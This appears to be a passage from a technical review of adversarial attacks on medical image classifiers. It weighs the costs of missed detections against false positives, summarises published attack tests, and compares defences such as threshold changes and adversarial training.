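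This matters for one of Zhang and Evans's own results. They trained networks to read handwritten digits. When an attacker made a digit read as a larger one, the cost grew with the square of the difference. Ordinary cost-sensitive training, which ignores attacks, cut the average cost on unaltered images from 0.054 to 0.016. The robust cost stayed at 85.197, and Zhang and Evans conclude that such training does nothing for robustness. But the largest cost for a single error, reading a 0 as a 9, is only 81. The formula can give no value higher than 85.197 on that test set, so the proof did not rule out any costly error on any image for either network. Real attacks might still have done more damage to one network than to the other.

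The later paper *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies the measure to networks that classify photographs of skin lesions. It sets the cost of calling a malignant lesion benign at ten times that of the reverse error. Across eight training methods, some designed to lower this cost, accuracy stayed between 80.5% and 83.2% while robust cost ranged from 1.17 to 1.70.

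### Attacks that seek cost instead of errors

Standard attacks are designed to cause as many errors as possible, but an attacker who wants to do harm might prefer fewer, more serious errors. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack, 2019) gives early evidence that these two aims conflict, although its experiments used everyday photographs instead of medical images.

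Hartnett and colleagues randomly labelled 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes sensitive, to stand in for malignant tumours, and the other 900 insensitive. They assigned largely arbitrary costs to the errors: 200 for calling a sensitive image insensitive, 5 for the reverse, 2 for confusing two sensitive classes, and 1 for confusing two insensitive ones.

Three attacks were run on a network already trained to resist attacks, each using projected gradient descent with ten steps and a budget of 16 brightness levels. The first pushed each image towards a random wrong class, and the second pushed it towards a class with a high cost of confusion. The third, called the maxi-min attack, uses the network's own probabilities to calculate the expected cost of every possible answer, then changes the image to make the lowest of those costs as high as possible.

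The network was scored twice, first using the most probable class as its answer and then using the class with the lowest expected cost.

| Attack | Accuracy, most probable class | Mean cost | Accuracy, cheapest class | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 6.47 | 61.2% | 2.38 |
| Random targets | 57.0% | 8.44 | 41.4% | 2.94 |
| Costly targets | 56.9% | 8.45 | 41.0% | 2.98 |
| Maxi-min | 60.1% | 13.94 | 49.2% | 3.50 |

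When the network gave its most probable class, accuracy was 60.1% under the maxi-min attack and 57.0% under random targeting, but the maxi-min attack had the higher mean cost, 13.94 compared with 8.44. A tester who ranked the attacks by accuracy would therefore have rated the most harmful attack as the weakest. The attack also transferred when Hartnett and colleagues tried the same altered images on two other networks, with mean costs of 11.68 and 12.03, compared with 8.80 and 9.47 for random targeting.

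Targeting costly classes raised the cost barely more than targeting random ones, which surprised Hartnett and colleagues. This may be partly because the attacks ran for only ten steps. With 100 or 200 steps, many of them became much stronger, and the maxi-min attack did less well relative to the others when the network chose the lowest-cost class. It remained much stronger than the others when the network chose the most probable class. All the cost-based attacks also assume that the attacker knows the defender's cost matrix.

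The maxi-min attack is of little use against a classifier that chooses only between disease and normal. If a missed detection costs 20 times as much as a false positive, the lower of the two answers' expected costs peaks at the operating threshold of 4.8%, where the two costs are equal. The attack would therefore push every score towards that threshold rather than across it. With two classes, each image has only one possible wrong answer, so the ordinary disease-to-normal and normal-to-disease attacks already cause the highest-cost error available.

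An attacker trying to raise the cost can still choose which patients to attack. Against Model A, altering a diseased patient's image adds an average of 10.8 to the cost, while altering a healthy patient's image adds 0.09. Even against Model B, which is much easier to push towards false alarms, the figures are 1.8 and 0.54. An attacker who knows the diagnoses but can alter only a few images would choose diseased patients against either model, and would move on to healthy patients only after altering the images of all 100 patients with cancer.

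Cost-seeking attacks matter more for classifiers with many diagnoses, such as those that name the type of skin lesion. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) studies attacks that move an image from one broad group of classes to another, and notes that designers can define the groups according to the errors they most want to avoid. For skin lesions, the groups could be malignant and benign, so mistaking one type of harmless mole for another would not count.

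Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021), in *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, found a conflict similar to the one in Hartnett and colleagues' results. They used photographs of 1,010 kinds of living things arranged in a family tree, and measured the severity of a mistake by the distance between the true and predicted classes on the tree. Of their three new attacks, the one that caused the most severe mistakes succeeded least often. They averaged severity over misclassified images only, so a tester would have to multiply that average by the error rate to get the total harm.

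*On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) applies the same idea beyond classification. It adapts the fast gradient sign method to worsen the decision based on a model's prediction, whether or not the prediction itself becomes less accurate.

### When nobody knows the attack rate

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, argue that nobody can predict how many attacks a classifier will face or what kind, so they recommend testing a series of "what-if" scenarios that each set an attack rate for every class. In their spam-filter example, the rate is 100% for spam and 0% for legitimate email, since honest senders have no reason to attack the filter. A medical classifier needs scenarios where attackers alter images of diseased patients to cause missed detections, and others where they alter images of healthy patients to cause false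 positives.

For Models A and B at 1% prevalence and 20 to 1, a range of scenarios looks like this.

| Attack rate, diseased images | Attack rate, normal images | Cost of Model A | Cost of Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1,201 | 1,192 |
| 1% | 1% | 1,210 | 1,245 |
| 10% | 1% | 1,307 | 1,261 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,387 | 1,743 |

Model A has the lower cost whenever the attack rate on normal images is more than about a fifth of the rate on diseased ones. The overall level of attack doesn't affect the ranking, because the two models have the same error rates on clean images. A tester who doesn't know whether attackers will alter 1% or 10% of images may still know which kind they would mostly alter, which is enough to choose a model in this case.

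When an evaluation assumes a single attack rate, that choice can determine whether a defense appears to help. Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, tested ways to protect a traffic-sign classifier from stickers on the signs, and assumed that half of all signs had been attacked. At that rate, smoothing the image with a median filter gave 52% accuracy, slightly better than the unprotected classifier's 50%. But the filter also made the classifier misread a third of the unattacked signs. If only 1% of signs had stickers, accuracy would be 66% with the filter and 99% without it.

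A tester can also assign probabilities to several attack rates. *Adversarial classification* (2018) instead assigns probabilities to what the attacker wants and believes, and uses them to predict how the attacker is likely to act. A hospital's calculation is simpler if the error rates under attack stay fixed, because expected cost then rises linearly with the attack rate and depends only on the average rate. A 10% chance that an attacker alters every image has the same expected cost as an attacker who is certain to alter 10% of them. A hospital may still fear the first case more, because it could lose most of a year's screening at once.

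Attack rates may also depend on the classifier. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) models an attacker who acts only when the gain exceeds the cost by some margin. Suppose the dishonest clinic earns $200 from each extra false alarm and spends $50 on altering each image. Against Model A, where 9% of altered normal images become new false alarms, it would earn an average of $18 per image, which is less than it spends, so it would not attack. Against Model B, where the figure is 54%, it would earn $108 per image and go ahead. Using the same attack rate for both models would understate Model A's advantage.

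Game theory treats the hospital and the attacker as two players who each anticipate the other. Suppose the hospital picks a model and the attacker picks one class of image to alter completely. In the first table, Model A costs 2,270 or 2,081, depending on the class attacked, and Model B costs 1,370 or 6,536. The hospital should mostly choose Model A, which never costs more than 2,270. Sending a random 3.5% of patients to Model B would do slightly better, with an expected cost of about 2,238 whichever class the attacker picks. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) finds that a defender must randomise between options in its model of attack detection. In the screening example, the gain of 32 false alarms per 10,000 patients would hardly justify running two classifiers.

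Hartnett and colleagues set up a similar game between six attacks and four ways of choosing the network's answer. Neither side could gain by changing only its own choice when the attacker used the maxi-min attack and the network chose the class with the lowest expected cost, both with recalibrated probabilities. The mean cost was then 3.39, and without recalibration the attacker would have achieved 3.38, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

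Game-theoretic models help predict what an attacker will do, but they don't estimate the attack rate. Dritsoula and colleagues assume that the probability of facing an attacker is known. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) makes the same assumption, but allows the defender to be unsure of the attacker's type.

The remaining option is to assume the worst and set both attack rates to 100%. Dritsoula and colleagues call such worst-case assumptions "overly pessimistic in practice", because real attackers seldom aim simply to maximise the defender's losses. The dishonest clinic, for example, wants fees and gains nothing from hiding a cancer.

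Planning for the worst case can also make excessive spending on protection seem justified. For Model A, a full attack adds 1,971 to the cost per 10,000 patients, so a hospital that planned for it would pay almost that much for complete protection, even if no attack came. It might even stop screening, because recalling nobody costs 2,000 and Model A under full attack costs 3,161. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) proves more generally that a decision chosen for the worst case can't have a higher utility than the best decision for normal conditions, and that allowing the attacker larger changes can only lower the utility the hospital can guarantee.

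A worst case measures how much damage a stated attacker could do, and a hospital needn't treat it as a forecast. The hospital can use the same figures to work out how common attacks would have to be to justify a response. If protecting every image cost as much as 100 false alarms per 10,000 patients and stopped all attacks, it would be worthwhile with Model A once attackers altered about 5% of images in each class. Abandoning screening would make sense only if they altered more than 41% for Model A, or 15% for Model B. Few people would expect attacks on 41% of a hospital's images, so the worst case gives no good reason to stop using Model A. It is much harder to judge whether the rate might reach 5%, and the decision to pay for protection depends on that judgement.

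## What published attack tests show about each error

The cost formula requires both error rates under attack, but most published tests of medical classifiers report a single figure that combines them, such as accuracy or AUC. A reader can sometimes calculate the two rates, or narrow them down, from other numbers in the paper. Where this is possible, the results conflict on which error is easier to cause.

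### The first tests

In their 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues attacked three classifiers, which detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lung in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin photographs. Each was a ResNet-50 network pretrained on everyday photographs from ImageNet and then trained on medical images. The attack was projected gradient descent with 20 steps and a budget of 0.02 in the units of the network's input. Accuracy before the attack ranged from 87.6% to 94.9%, and the attack, with white-box access, cut it to 0% on all three tasks. Because the classifiers got every image wrong, both error rates can be worked out from accuracy alone, and the missed-detection and false-positive rates were each 100%.

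The black-box results are harder to split into missed detections and false positives. The team computed each perturbation on a second network of the same design, then tried it on the target. Accuracy fell to 0.01% on the retinal photographs, 15.1% on the X-rays and 37.9% on the skin photographs. For the skin classifier, the AUC of 0.071 limits the possible error rates. Sensitivity multiplied by specificity can't exceed AUC, because a diseased image above the threshold always outscores a normal image below it. Since accuracy was 37.9%, the classifier must have correctly labeled at least 37.9% of one class, and so at most 0.071/0.379, or 19%, of the other. One error rate was therefore at least 81% and the other at most 62%, but the published figures don't show which was which.

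*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) tested white-box attacks with budgets of up to 1/255. It concludes that medical images are much easier to attack than everyday photographs, which often need a budget above 8/255. It reports accuracy and AUC for both classes together, so readers can't tell whether missed detections or false positives rose faster as the budget grew.

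### One perturbation for every image

These attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) instead tested universal perturbations, each a single pattern that an attacker can add to any image. They trained seven kinds of network on each of three tasks: sorting skin lesions into seven classes, sorting retinal scans into one normal and three diseased classes, and detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. The perturbations were almost imperceptible, with an ℓ2 norm 2% to 6% of the average image's.

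In one test, Hirano and colleagues tried to change as many results as possible on a set of 270 normal X-rays and 270 showing pneumonia. The perturbation changed 49.8% of the results from the VGG16 network and 49.3% of those from the closely related VGG19. VGG16 classified most images as pneumonia, so nearly all its errors were false positives, while VGG19 classified most as normal, so nearly all its errors were missed detections. When the researchers limited the largest change to any pixel instead of the perturbation's ℓ2 size, both networks classified most images as normal.

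Another test used perturbations designed to push images into a chosen class. Hirano and colleagues report the share of all test images that ended up in that class, including those that already belonged there. Since the two X-ray classes, normal and pneumonia, were the same size, the missed-detection rate when the target is normal is at least twice that share minus 100%. Inception V3 classified 96.1% of images as normal under this attack, so it missed at least 92.2% of the pneumonia cases. When the target was pneumonia, the share was 93.3%, which gives a false-positive rate of at least 86.6%. The same calculation for all seven networks gives minimum missed-detection rates of 90% to 97% and minimum false-positive rates of 84% to 90%.

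The retinal scans came from four classes of equal size, three diseased and one normal, so the missed-detection rate is at least (4 × share of images called normal − 1)/3. This minimum is 10% for VGG16, about 22% for VGG19 and two other networks, and about 80% for the remaining three. When the attack targeted abnormal blood-vessel growth, one of the three diseases, the minimum false-positive rates ranged from 52% to 94%. VGG16 had one of the highest, at 91%. It was easier to push towards false positives than towards missed detections, although the same network design had shown no such difference on X-rays.

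The skin results are harder to separate by type of error. Attacks pushed images into the mole class with a success rate of about 90%, but two-thirds of the test images already showed harmless moles, so that rate is a poor measure of how many melanomas the network missed.

Hirano and colleagues also retrained Inception V3 on attacked retinal scans. After five rounds, a new perturbation changed only 13.1% of the network's results, down from 70.2%. But the network still misclassified about 40% of the normal scans. These roughly 340 scans accounted for about three-quarters of the 440 or so changed results, so a hospital that saw only the 13.1% figure would greatly underestimate the false alarms.

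### When the attacker has a different network

The success of a black-box attack depends on how closely the attacker's surrogate model resembles the target. In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) varied whether both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, whether they shared an architecture and whether they were trained on the same images. The networks detected diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, fourteen findings in chest X-rays and cancer spread in lymph node slides. The perturbation budget was 1% of the brightness range, or about 2.5/255, and the results are averages over the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent.

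| Target and surrogate | AUC, retina | AUC, chest X-ray | AUC, lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different architectures | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Target without pretraining, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Neither pretrained, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
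| Neither pretrained, different architectures | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Neither pretrained, same architecture, different training images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

Pretraining on ImageNet made the attacks transfer much better on retinal photographs and X-rays, but not on lymph node slides, where it hadn't improved ordinary performance either. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretrained networks are more alike because they keep some of what they learned from ImageNet. Training the surrogate on different images from those used for the target model weakened the attack on all three tasks, even though both sets came from the same collection.

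This may explain why Finlayson and colleagues' black-box attacks worked so well. Their target and surrogate networks were both pretrained and had the same architecture, and Bortsova and colleagues list this work among studies that trained both networks on the same data. An outsider who had to guess the architecture and collect new images would probably do worse.

Keeping the training data private did not reliably protect the classifier, though. In a further experiment, the retinal target was trained on about 3,900 images and the surrogate on about 39,000 different ones. With pretraining and a shared architecture, the attack reduced the target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. Without pretraining, the target's AUC was 0.61 before the attack, too low to be of much use, and fell only to 0.60.

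We can infer much about the separate error rates only from the AUC of 0.00. An AUC that low means that nearly every attacked normal image receives a higher score than nearly every attacked diseased image, so at least one error rate must be close to 100% at any operating threshold.

Universal perturbations transferred less well. Patterns that Hirano and colleagues computed on Inception V3 changed about 45% of other architectures' results on skin lesions, 10% on X-rays and 2% on retinal scans. A low error rate under attacks from a single badly matched surrogate is therefore weak evidence of safety. A tester estimating what an outsider could do should use image-by-image attacks from several surrogates, including a pretrained one with the target's architecture.

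### Tests published in 2026

The April 2026 study *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* helps explain why undefended classifiers fail so completely. Researchers altered training images by at most 4/255 per pixel so that a network would assign each one to a randomly chosen class. They then trained a new network only on the altered images, labelled with those classes. A radiologist would see no change in the images and would think many of the labels were wrong. The new network still reached a balanced accuracy of 81.62% on ordinary chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small images for detecting pneumonia. The faint patterns that an attacker changes therefore carry real diagnostic information, and a classifier learns to use them because they improve its results.

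Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the balanced accuracy of ordinary networks fell to about 0%, while networks trained on attacked images (adversarial training) kept between 57% and 74%. The adversarially trained networks did worse on unaltered images. On tissue slides, for example, their balanced accuracy was 76.08%, compared with 88.55% for ordinary networks.

For pneumonia, the attack lowered the adversarially trained network's balanced accuracy from 83.68% to 73.85%, so its missed-detection and false-positive rates rose by a combined 19.7 percentage points. The effect of that rise can be estimated for 10,000 screened patients if every image is attacked and each missed detection counts as 20 false positives. At a prevalence of 1%, the attack would add the equivalent of about 390 false positives if the whole rise were in missed detections, and about 1,950 if it were all in false positives. At a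 prevalence of 20%, missed detections would add more, about 7,860 compared with 1,570, although balanced accuracy is the same in all four cases.

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, June 2026) tested attacks on a program that looks for faint objects in CT images and that hospitals could use to find the lowest workable radiation dose. The program rates its confidence that an object is present from 0 (no object) to 3 (certain). The fast gradient sign method changed the rating of up to about 75% of images, and an attack that searches for the smallest effective change succeeded on 52%. These results also can't be split into missed detections and false positives, because any change of rating counts as a success. Lowering a 3 to a 2 counts the same as lowering it to 0, which hides the object completely.

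### Which error is easier to cause?

A strong white-box attack on an undefended network drives both the missed-detection rate and the false-positive rate to 100%, so neither error is harder to cause. One can be harder to cause than the other only when something limits the attacker, such as a small attack budget, a universal perturbation or a network trained to resist attacks. The clearest evidence of a difference comes from attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount.

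Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, attacked an open-source IBM program that finds dividing cells in images of breast tumours. They could see only the score it returned for each image. Their method starts with 200 candidate changes, each of which recolours one pixel. It then repeatedly combines and alters these changes, keeping those that move the score in the intended direction. They attacked only images that the program already classified correctly and confidently.

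Changing a single pixel hid the dividing cell in 3,407 of 5,343 images (64%), but created a false detection in 173 of 80,725 normal images (0.2%). The paper reports success rates of 91% and 84%, but these exclude every attack whose search stopped after the first set of candidates, which happened for 30% of the images with a dividing cell and 99.7% of the normal ones. An error rate under attack has to include those attacks. Because so many searches stopped early, a better search might have fooled the program on more normal images.

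Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, used a similar search and mostly found the opposite. On pneumonia X-rays, changing one pixel succeeded on 64% of normal images and none of the diseased ones. With three pixels, the figures were 70% and 0%.

They report one exception, a set of chest X-rays with fourteen possible diseases, where they conclude that disease-to-normal attacks are easier because 156 diseased images became normal while 95 normal images became diseased. But they attacked 400 diseased images and only 100 normal ones, so 39% of the diseased images became normal and 95% of the normal images became diseased. False positives were therefore easier to cause on this set too. The 39% may be too low, because the attack stopped as soon as any label changed, even if the new label was another disease.

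The table gives the results that can be separated into missed detections and false positives. The percentages for Hirano and colleagues are minimum error rates calculated from their overall figures, and each range covers seven networks. The percentages for Korpihalkola and colleagues and for the last three rows are calculated from counts or from rates for each class.

| Study | Images | Attack | Diseased called normal | Normal called diseased |
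|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano and colleagues | Chest X-rays, pneumonia | Universal | 90–97% | 84–90% |
| Hirano and colleagues | Retinal scans | Universal | 10–80% | 52–94% |
| Korpihalkola and colleagues | Breast tumour tissue | One pixel | 64% | 0.2% |
| Tsai and colleagues | Chest X-rays, pneumonia | One pixel | 0% | 64% |
| Tsai and colleagues | Retinal scans | One pixel | 0–3%, by disease | 62% |
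| Tsai and colleagues | Chest X-rays, COVID-19 and pneumonia | One pixel | 2% | 21% |
| Tsai and colleagues | Chest X-rays, fourteen diseases | One pixel | 39% | 95% |
| Tsai and colleagues | Skin lesions | One pixel | 15% | 28% |

The two pneumonia results both come from ResNet-50 networks tested on X-rays from the same public collection. Tsai and colleagues could not hide pneumonia in any image by changing three pixels, while Hirano and colleagues hid it in at least 91% of images with a universal perturbation. So which error is easier to cause depends on the attack and on how the network was trained, not only on the disease and the network design.

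A network trained mostly on diseased images may lean towards reporting disease. Tsai and colleagues' pneumonia and COVID-19 training sets were both 73% diseased, and they trained their fourteen-disease classifier on no normal images. False positives were easier to cause than missed detections in all three classifiers. When Hirano and colleagues trained on equal numbers of normal and pneumonia X-rays, the two errors were about equally easy to cause. Their retinal training set had four classes of equal size, but three were diseases, so 75% of the images were diseased, and false positives were again easier to cause.

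Class imbalance doesn't fully explain which error is easier to cause. Tsai and colleagues' retinal set was nearly balanced, with 53% of scans diseased, yet the attack worked on 62% of normal scans and at most 3% of those with any one disease. False positives were also easier to cause in their skin set, although its 79% share of harmless lesions should have made them harder. Dermatofibroma, a rare harmless growth, accounted for 60 of the 83 false positives in that set. Without it, the attack succeeded on 12% of harmless lesions and 15% of diseased ones.

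An attack's objective can also make one error more common than the other. Hirano and colleagues suggest that their untargeted perturbation pushed skin lesions into rare classes because this changes the most results. By the same logic, an untargeted universal perturbation computed on screening images, almost all of them normal, would tend to cause false positives even if the classifier were just as easy to push toward missed detections.

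If normal images already score close to the operating threshold, a small change will push them over it. This fits Tsai and colleagues' pneumonia classifier, which missed no diseased images before the attack but called 35% of normal ones pneumonia. If the 100 normal images they attacked were typical and included such errors, changing one pixel altered about 29 results rather than 64. Threshold position could also explain why Zhou and colleagues' mammogram classifier, which missed many cancers before the attack, was easier to push towards missed detections.

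In two tests, the classifier's results before the attack didn't explain which error was easier to cause. Korpihalkola and colleagues chose diseased images that scored at least 0.9 and normal ones that scored at most 0.1, so both groups were at least 0.4 from the threshold of 0.5. The attack's success rate was 64% for the diseased images and 0.2% for the normal ones. Tsai and colleagues' retinal classifier recognised all the normal scans before the attack but only 79% of those with drusen, small deposits under the retina. Changing one pixel still made it label far more normal scans as diseased than drusen scans as normal.

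Korpihalkola and colleagues suspect that the IBM program had learned to look for large dark blobs. One bright pixel might break up a blob, but it can't create one in normal tissue. This would also explain why changing a few pixels never hid pneumonia, which can cloud a large part of the lung. It doesn't explain why changing one pixel could make a normal lung look diseased. It also doesn't fit the results for the fourteen-disease X-rays, where nodules, which are small, were classified as normal in 28% of attacks, while infiltration, which is more spread out, was classified as normal in 54%.

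The number of possible wrong answers probably also matters. In the fourteen-disease set, an image counts as normal only if all fourteen disease scores are below 50%. An attacker can therefore cause a false positive by raising any one score to 50%, but must lower every score that is at or above 50% to hide disease. The retinal and COVID-19 classifiers also had more than one disease class that a normal image could be mistaken for. The number of wrong answers can't explain the pneumonia result, because that classifier had only two classes.

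Class imbalance in the training data is the explanation that fits the most results, but the studies differ in too many ways to confirm it. A better test would train one network design on the same set of images, vary the share that show disease, and attack both classes with the same method and budget. Until someone does this, testers have no good reason to measure only one type of error and assume that attacks are less likely to cause the other.

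### From benchmark images to the clinic

Most of these images are much smaller than the ones doctors use. The nonrobust-features study used images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and Korpihalkola and colleagues used 64 by 64 squares cut from much larger slides. Tsai and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels, and Hirano and colleagues used 299 by 299. Bortsova and colleagues used the largest images, retinal photographs of 512 by 512 pixels, which are still far smaller than a full-size mammogram.

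Shrinking an image can erase the visible signs of disease. If a chest X-ray covers 35 centimetres, each pixel of a 32-pixel-wide version covers about 1.1 centimetres, so a small lung nodule would fill one pixel at most. A classifier trained on such images can't learn much about nodules, so its missed-detection rate under attack is weak evidence of how often a classifier trained on full-size images would miss them.

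Image size also affects how much an attack can do within a given budget. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 by 32 one, so the same budget per pixel can have a larger total effect. This suggests that benchmarks with small images could make classifiers look safer than they are. But a network for larger images also has different weights, so nobody can calculate the error rate at one size from the rate at another. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* describes similar trends at higher resolution as expected but untested.

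For attacks that change a single pixel, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. One pixel is a larger part of a small image, and if the hospital's software shrinks a full-size scan before classifying it, averaging may blur out the altered pixel. The IBM program works on small squares, but pathologists count dividing cells over a much larger area, so hiding one cell may not change the patient's result.

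Wrong labels are another weakness of these tests. Tsai and colleagues showed a chest specialist an X-ray labelled as infiltration, and he thought it was probably normal. If he was right, a classifier that calls the image normal is correct, but a tester will count a missed detection. Label errors matter most when the measured rate is low. If 3% of the images labelled diseased are really normal, a classifier that makes no errors will appear to miss 3% of cases.

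None of these studies tested a product that regulators had cleared for sale, a medical foundation model (a large network trained on broad medical data and then adapted to many tasks), or a vision-language model (which takes both images and text). The IBM program was the closest to an outside product, since Korpihalkola and colleagues attacked it without modifying it. The other studies tested networks that researchers had trained themselves, and Balli and colleagues used scans of a plastic test object instead of patients.

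The benchmarks on X-rays, retinal photographs, skin lesions and tissue slides show that an undefended network can lose nearly all its accuracy to changes people can barely see. The separate rates of missed detections and false positives apply much less reliably to other classifiers, because they varied with the training mix, the network, the attack and the way each team counted successes. A hospital that needs both rates for its cost calculation has to measure them on its own classifier, using full-size images.

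## Judging defences by their effect on both errors

A defence can change four numbers: the missed-detection rate and the false-positive rate, each with and without an attack. Papers on defences usually report only accuracy on clean images and accuracy on attacked ones, so a defence that makes a classifier miss more cancers can look like an improvement. The rates without an attack deserve the most attention, because any rise in them means more errors at a hospital even if no one attacks its classifier.

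### Lowering the threshold

The simplest defence against missed detections is to lower the score at which the classifier reports disease. Suppose that, before conversion to values between 0 and 1, a classifier's scores for normal images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for diseased images follow a curve of the same width with a mean of 2.563. At a threshold of 1.28, each error rate is 10%, as in the screening example. An attack then moves every score by 1 in the direction the attacker wants.

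| | Threshold 1.28 | Threshold 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-detection rate, clean | 10% | 1.1% |
| Missed-detection rate under attack | 38.9% | 10% |
| False-positive rate, clean | 10% | 38.9% |
| False-positive rate under attack | 38.9% | 76.4% |

Lowering the threshold by 1 brings the missed-detection rate under attack back to 10%. But the classifier then flags 38.9% of clean normal images, and an attacker can cause false alarms in three-quarters of healthy patients.

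If 10,000 patients are screened at a prevalence of 1% and an attacker alters every diseased image but no normal ones, the lower threshold finds about 29 more cancers and raises about 2,860 more false alarms. It is worth using only if a missed cancer is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If the attacker alters 1% of the diseased images, the lower threshold finds about 9 more cancers, and a missed cancer would have to be more than about 315 times as bad as a false alarm to justify using it. The classifier would have missed nearly all of those 9 at the higher threshold even without an attack.

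At 20 to 1, 1.28 was not the best threshold for clean images in the first place. In this model, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is:

best threshold = d/2 + ln[(1 − prevalence) / (prevalence × cost ratio)] / d

Here d is the distance between the two means. For clean images the formula gives a threshold of 1.91, at which the classifier misses 25.5% of cancers and flags 2.8% of healthy patients. The cost is about 790, compared with 1,190 at a threshold of 1.28. If an attacker alters every diseased image, d shrinks to 1.563 and the best threshold falls to 1.80. Switching to it saves only about 6 out of a total cost of 1,549, so at this ratio the hospital has little reason to change the threshold.

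At the American estimate of 162 to 1, the best threshold falls much further, from 1.09 to 0.47. The change reduces the weighted error total by about 1,130 if attackers alter every diseased image and increases it by about 960 if they alter none. It helps only if they alter more than about 46% of diseased images. An attacker with a larger budget could also push the scores below the new threshold.

### Adversarial training

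In adversarial training, the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. At each step, the training program attacks the current network, then adjusts its weights so that it classifies the altered images correctly. Pal and colleagues used a simpler version. They made a set of attacked X-rays, added it to the training images and retrained the classifier. A tester must compute new attacks against the retrained network, because a real attacker would.

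The version in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* balances two aims:

loss = error on the clean image + β × difference between the outputs for the clean and attacked images

A larger β makes the network more robust to attack but worsens its results on clean images. The study set β to 5 and computed the attacks with ten steps of projected gradient descent. The formula doesn't weight the two errors differently, so it treats a diseased image whose prediction shifts towards normal as no worse than a normal image whose prediction shifts towards diseased.

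Adversarial training lowered these networks' balanced accuracy on clean images by between 2 and 12 percentage points. On retinal scans, for example, it fell from 82.90% to 72.60%. But the adversarially trained networks did better than ordinary ones on images that had been blurred, made noisy or changed in contrast, in every task except pneumonia. On distorted retinal scans, the ordinary network's balanced accuracy dropped to 27.72%, compared with 60.90% for the adversarially trained network. A hospital with varied scanners might value this, although the study used artificial distortions and did not test the less computationally demanding option of training an ordinary network on distorted images.

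*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes a loss of clean performance as the usual result in medical imaging, and Rodriguez and colleagues found such a loss on X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. But some losses are small. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, adversarial training lowered the AUC for classifying kidney cancer from 0.960 to 0.954 on clean slides, and the network still reached 0.932 under the strongest of three attack budgets. On a second task, the AUC on clean slides fell from 0.782 to 0.754. The attack budget used in training was 0.0015. If that is a share of the brightness range, it is about a tenth of the 4/255 in the nonrobust-features study, which may be why the losses were so small.

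*Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports no significant loss of AUC on chest X-rays. Its researchers attribute this to a large training set and to separate batch normalisation settings for clean and attacked images. Batch normalisation rescales signals inside a network according to their average and spread, and attacked images have different averages from clean ones. The pathology researchers tried the same technique and found that it protected the network well, but no better than ordinary adversarial training.

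Retraining can change the error rates without changing the AUC, because it can shift all the scores up or down. The tester should set a new threshold for the retrained network before comparing it with the old one.

Whether a defence is worth the accuracy it loses on clean images depends on how often images are attacked. Suppose an undefended classifier misses 10% of diseased patients and flags 10% of healthy ones on clean images, and gets every attacked image wrong. Adversarial training raises both error rates to 15% on clean images but holds them to 25% on attacked ones. If 1% of patients have the disease and a missed detection counts as 20 false positives, then without attacks the defended classifier's weighted error total is higher by the equivalent of 595 false positives per 10,000 patients. Its total becomes lower than the undefended classifier's once attackers alter about 6% of the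 images in each class.

### Which class adversarial training protects

Adversarial training may mostly benefit one class. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) argues that the training itself can cause this imbalance. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which cites the same line of work, says that classes that are already easy for a network gain much more than hard ones.

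Adversarially trained networks also perform poorly on rare classes. *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (2021) trained networks on small everyday photographs, with far fewer images in some classes than in others. Adversarial training widened the performance gap between common and rare classes, and robust accuracy on the rare ones was very low. In screening data the rare class is disease, so the same effect would appear as missed detections. None of these three works used medical images.

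*Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (2023) proves a similar result: standard adversarial training of a simple two-class classifier hurts the smaller class. The bell curves from the threshold example show how this can happen. Suppose 20% of the training images show disease and an attack can move each score by 0.5. For simplicity, suppose also that training can change only the threshold, which it sets to minimise the total number of errors.

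| | Trained on clean images | Trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.82 | 2.17 |
| Missed-detection rate, clean | 22.9% | 34.7% |
| False-positive rate, clean | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Missed-detection rate under attack | 40.5% | 54.2% |
| False-positive rate under attack | 9.3% | 4.8% |
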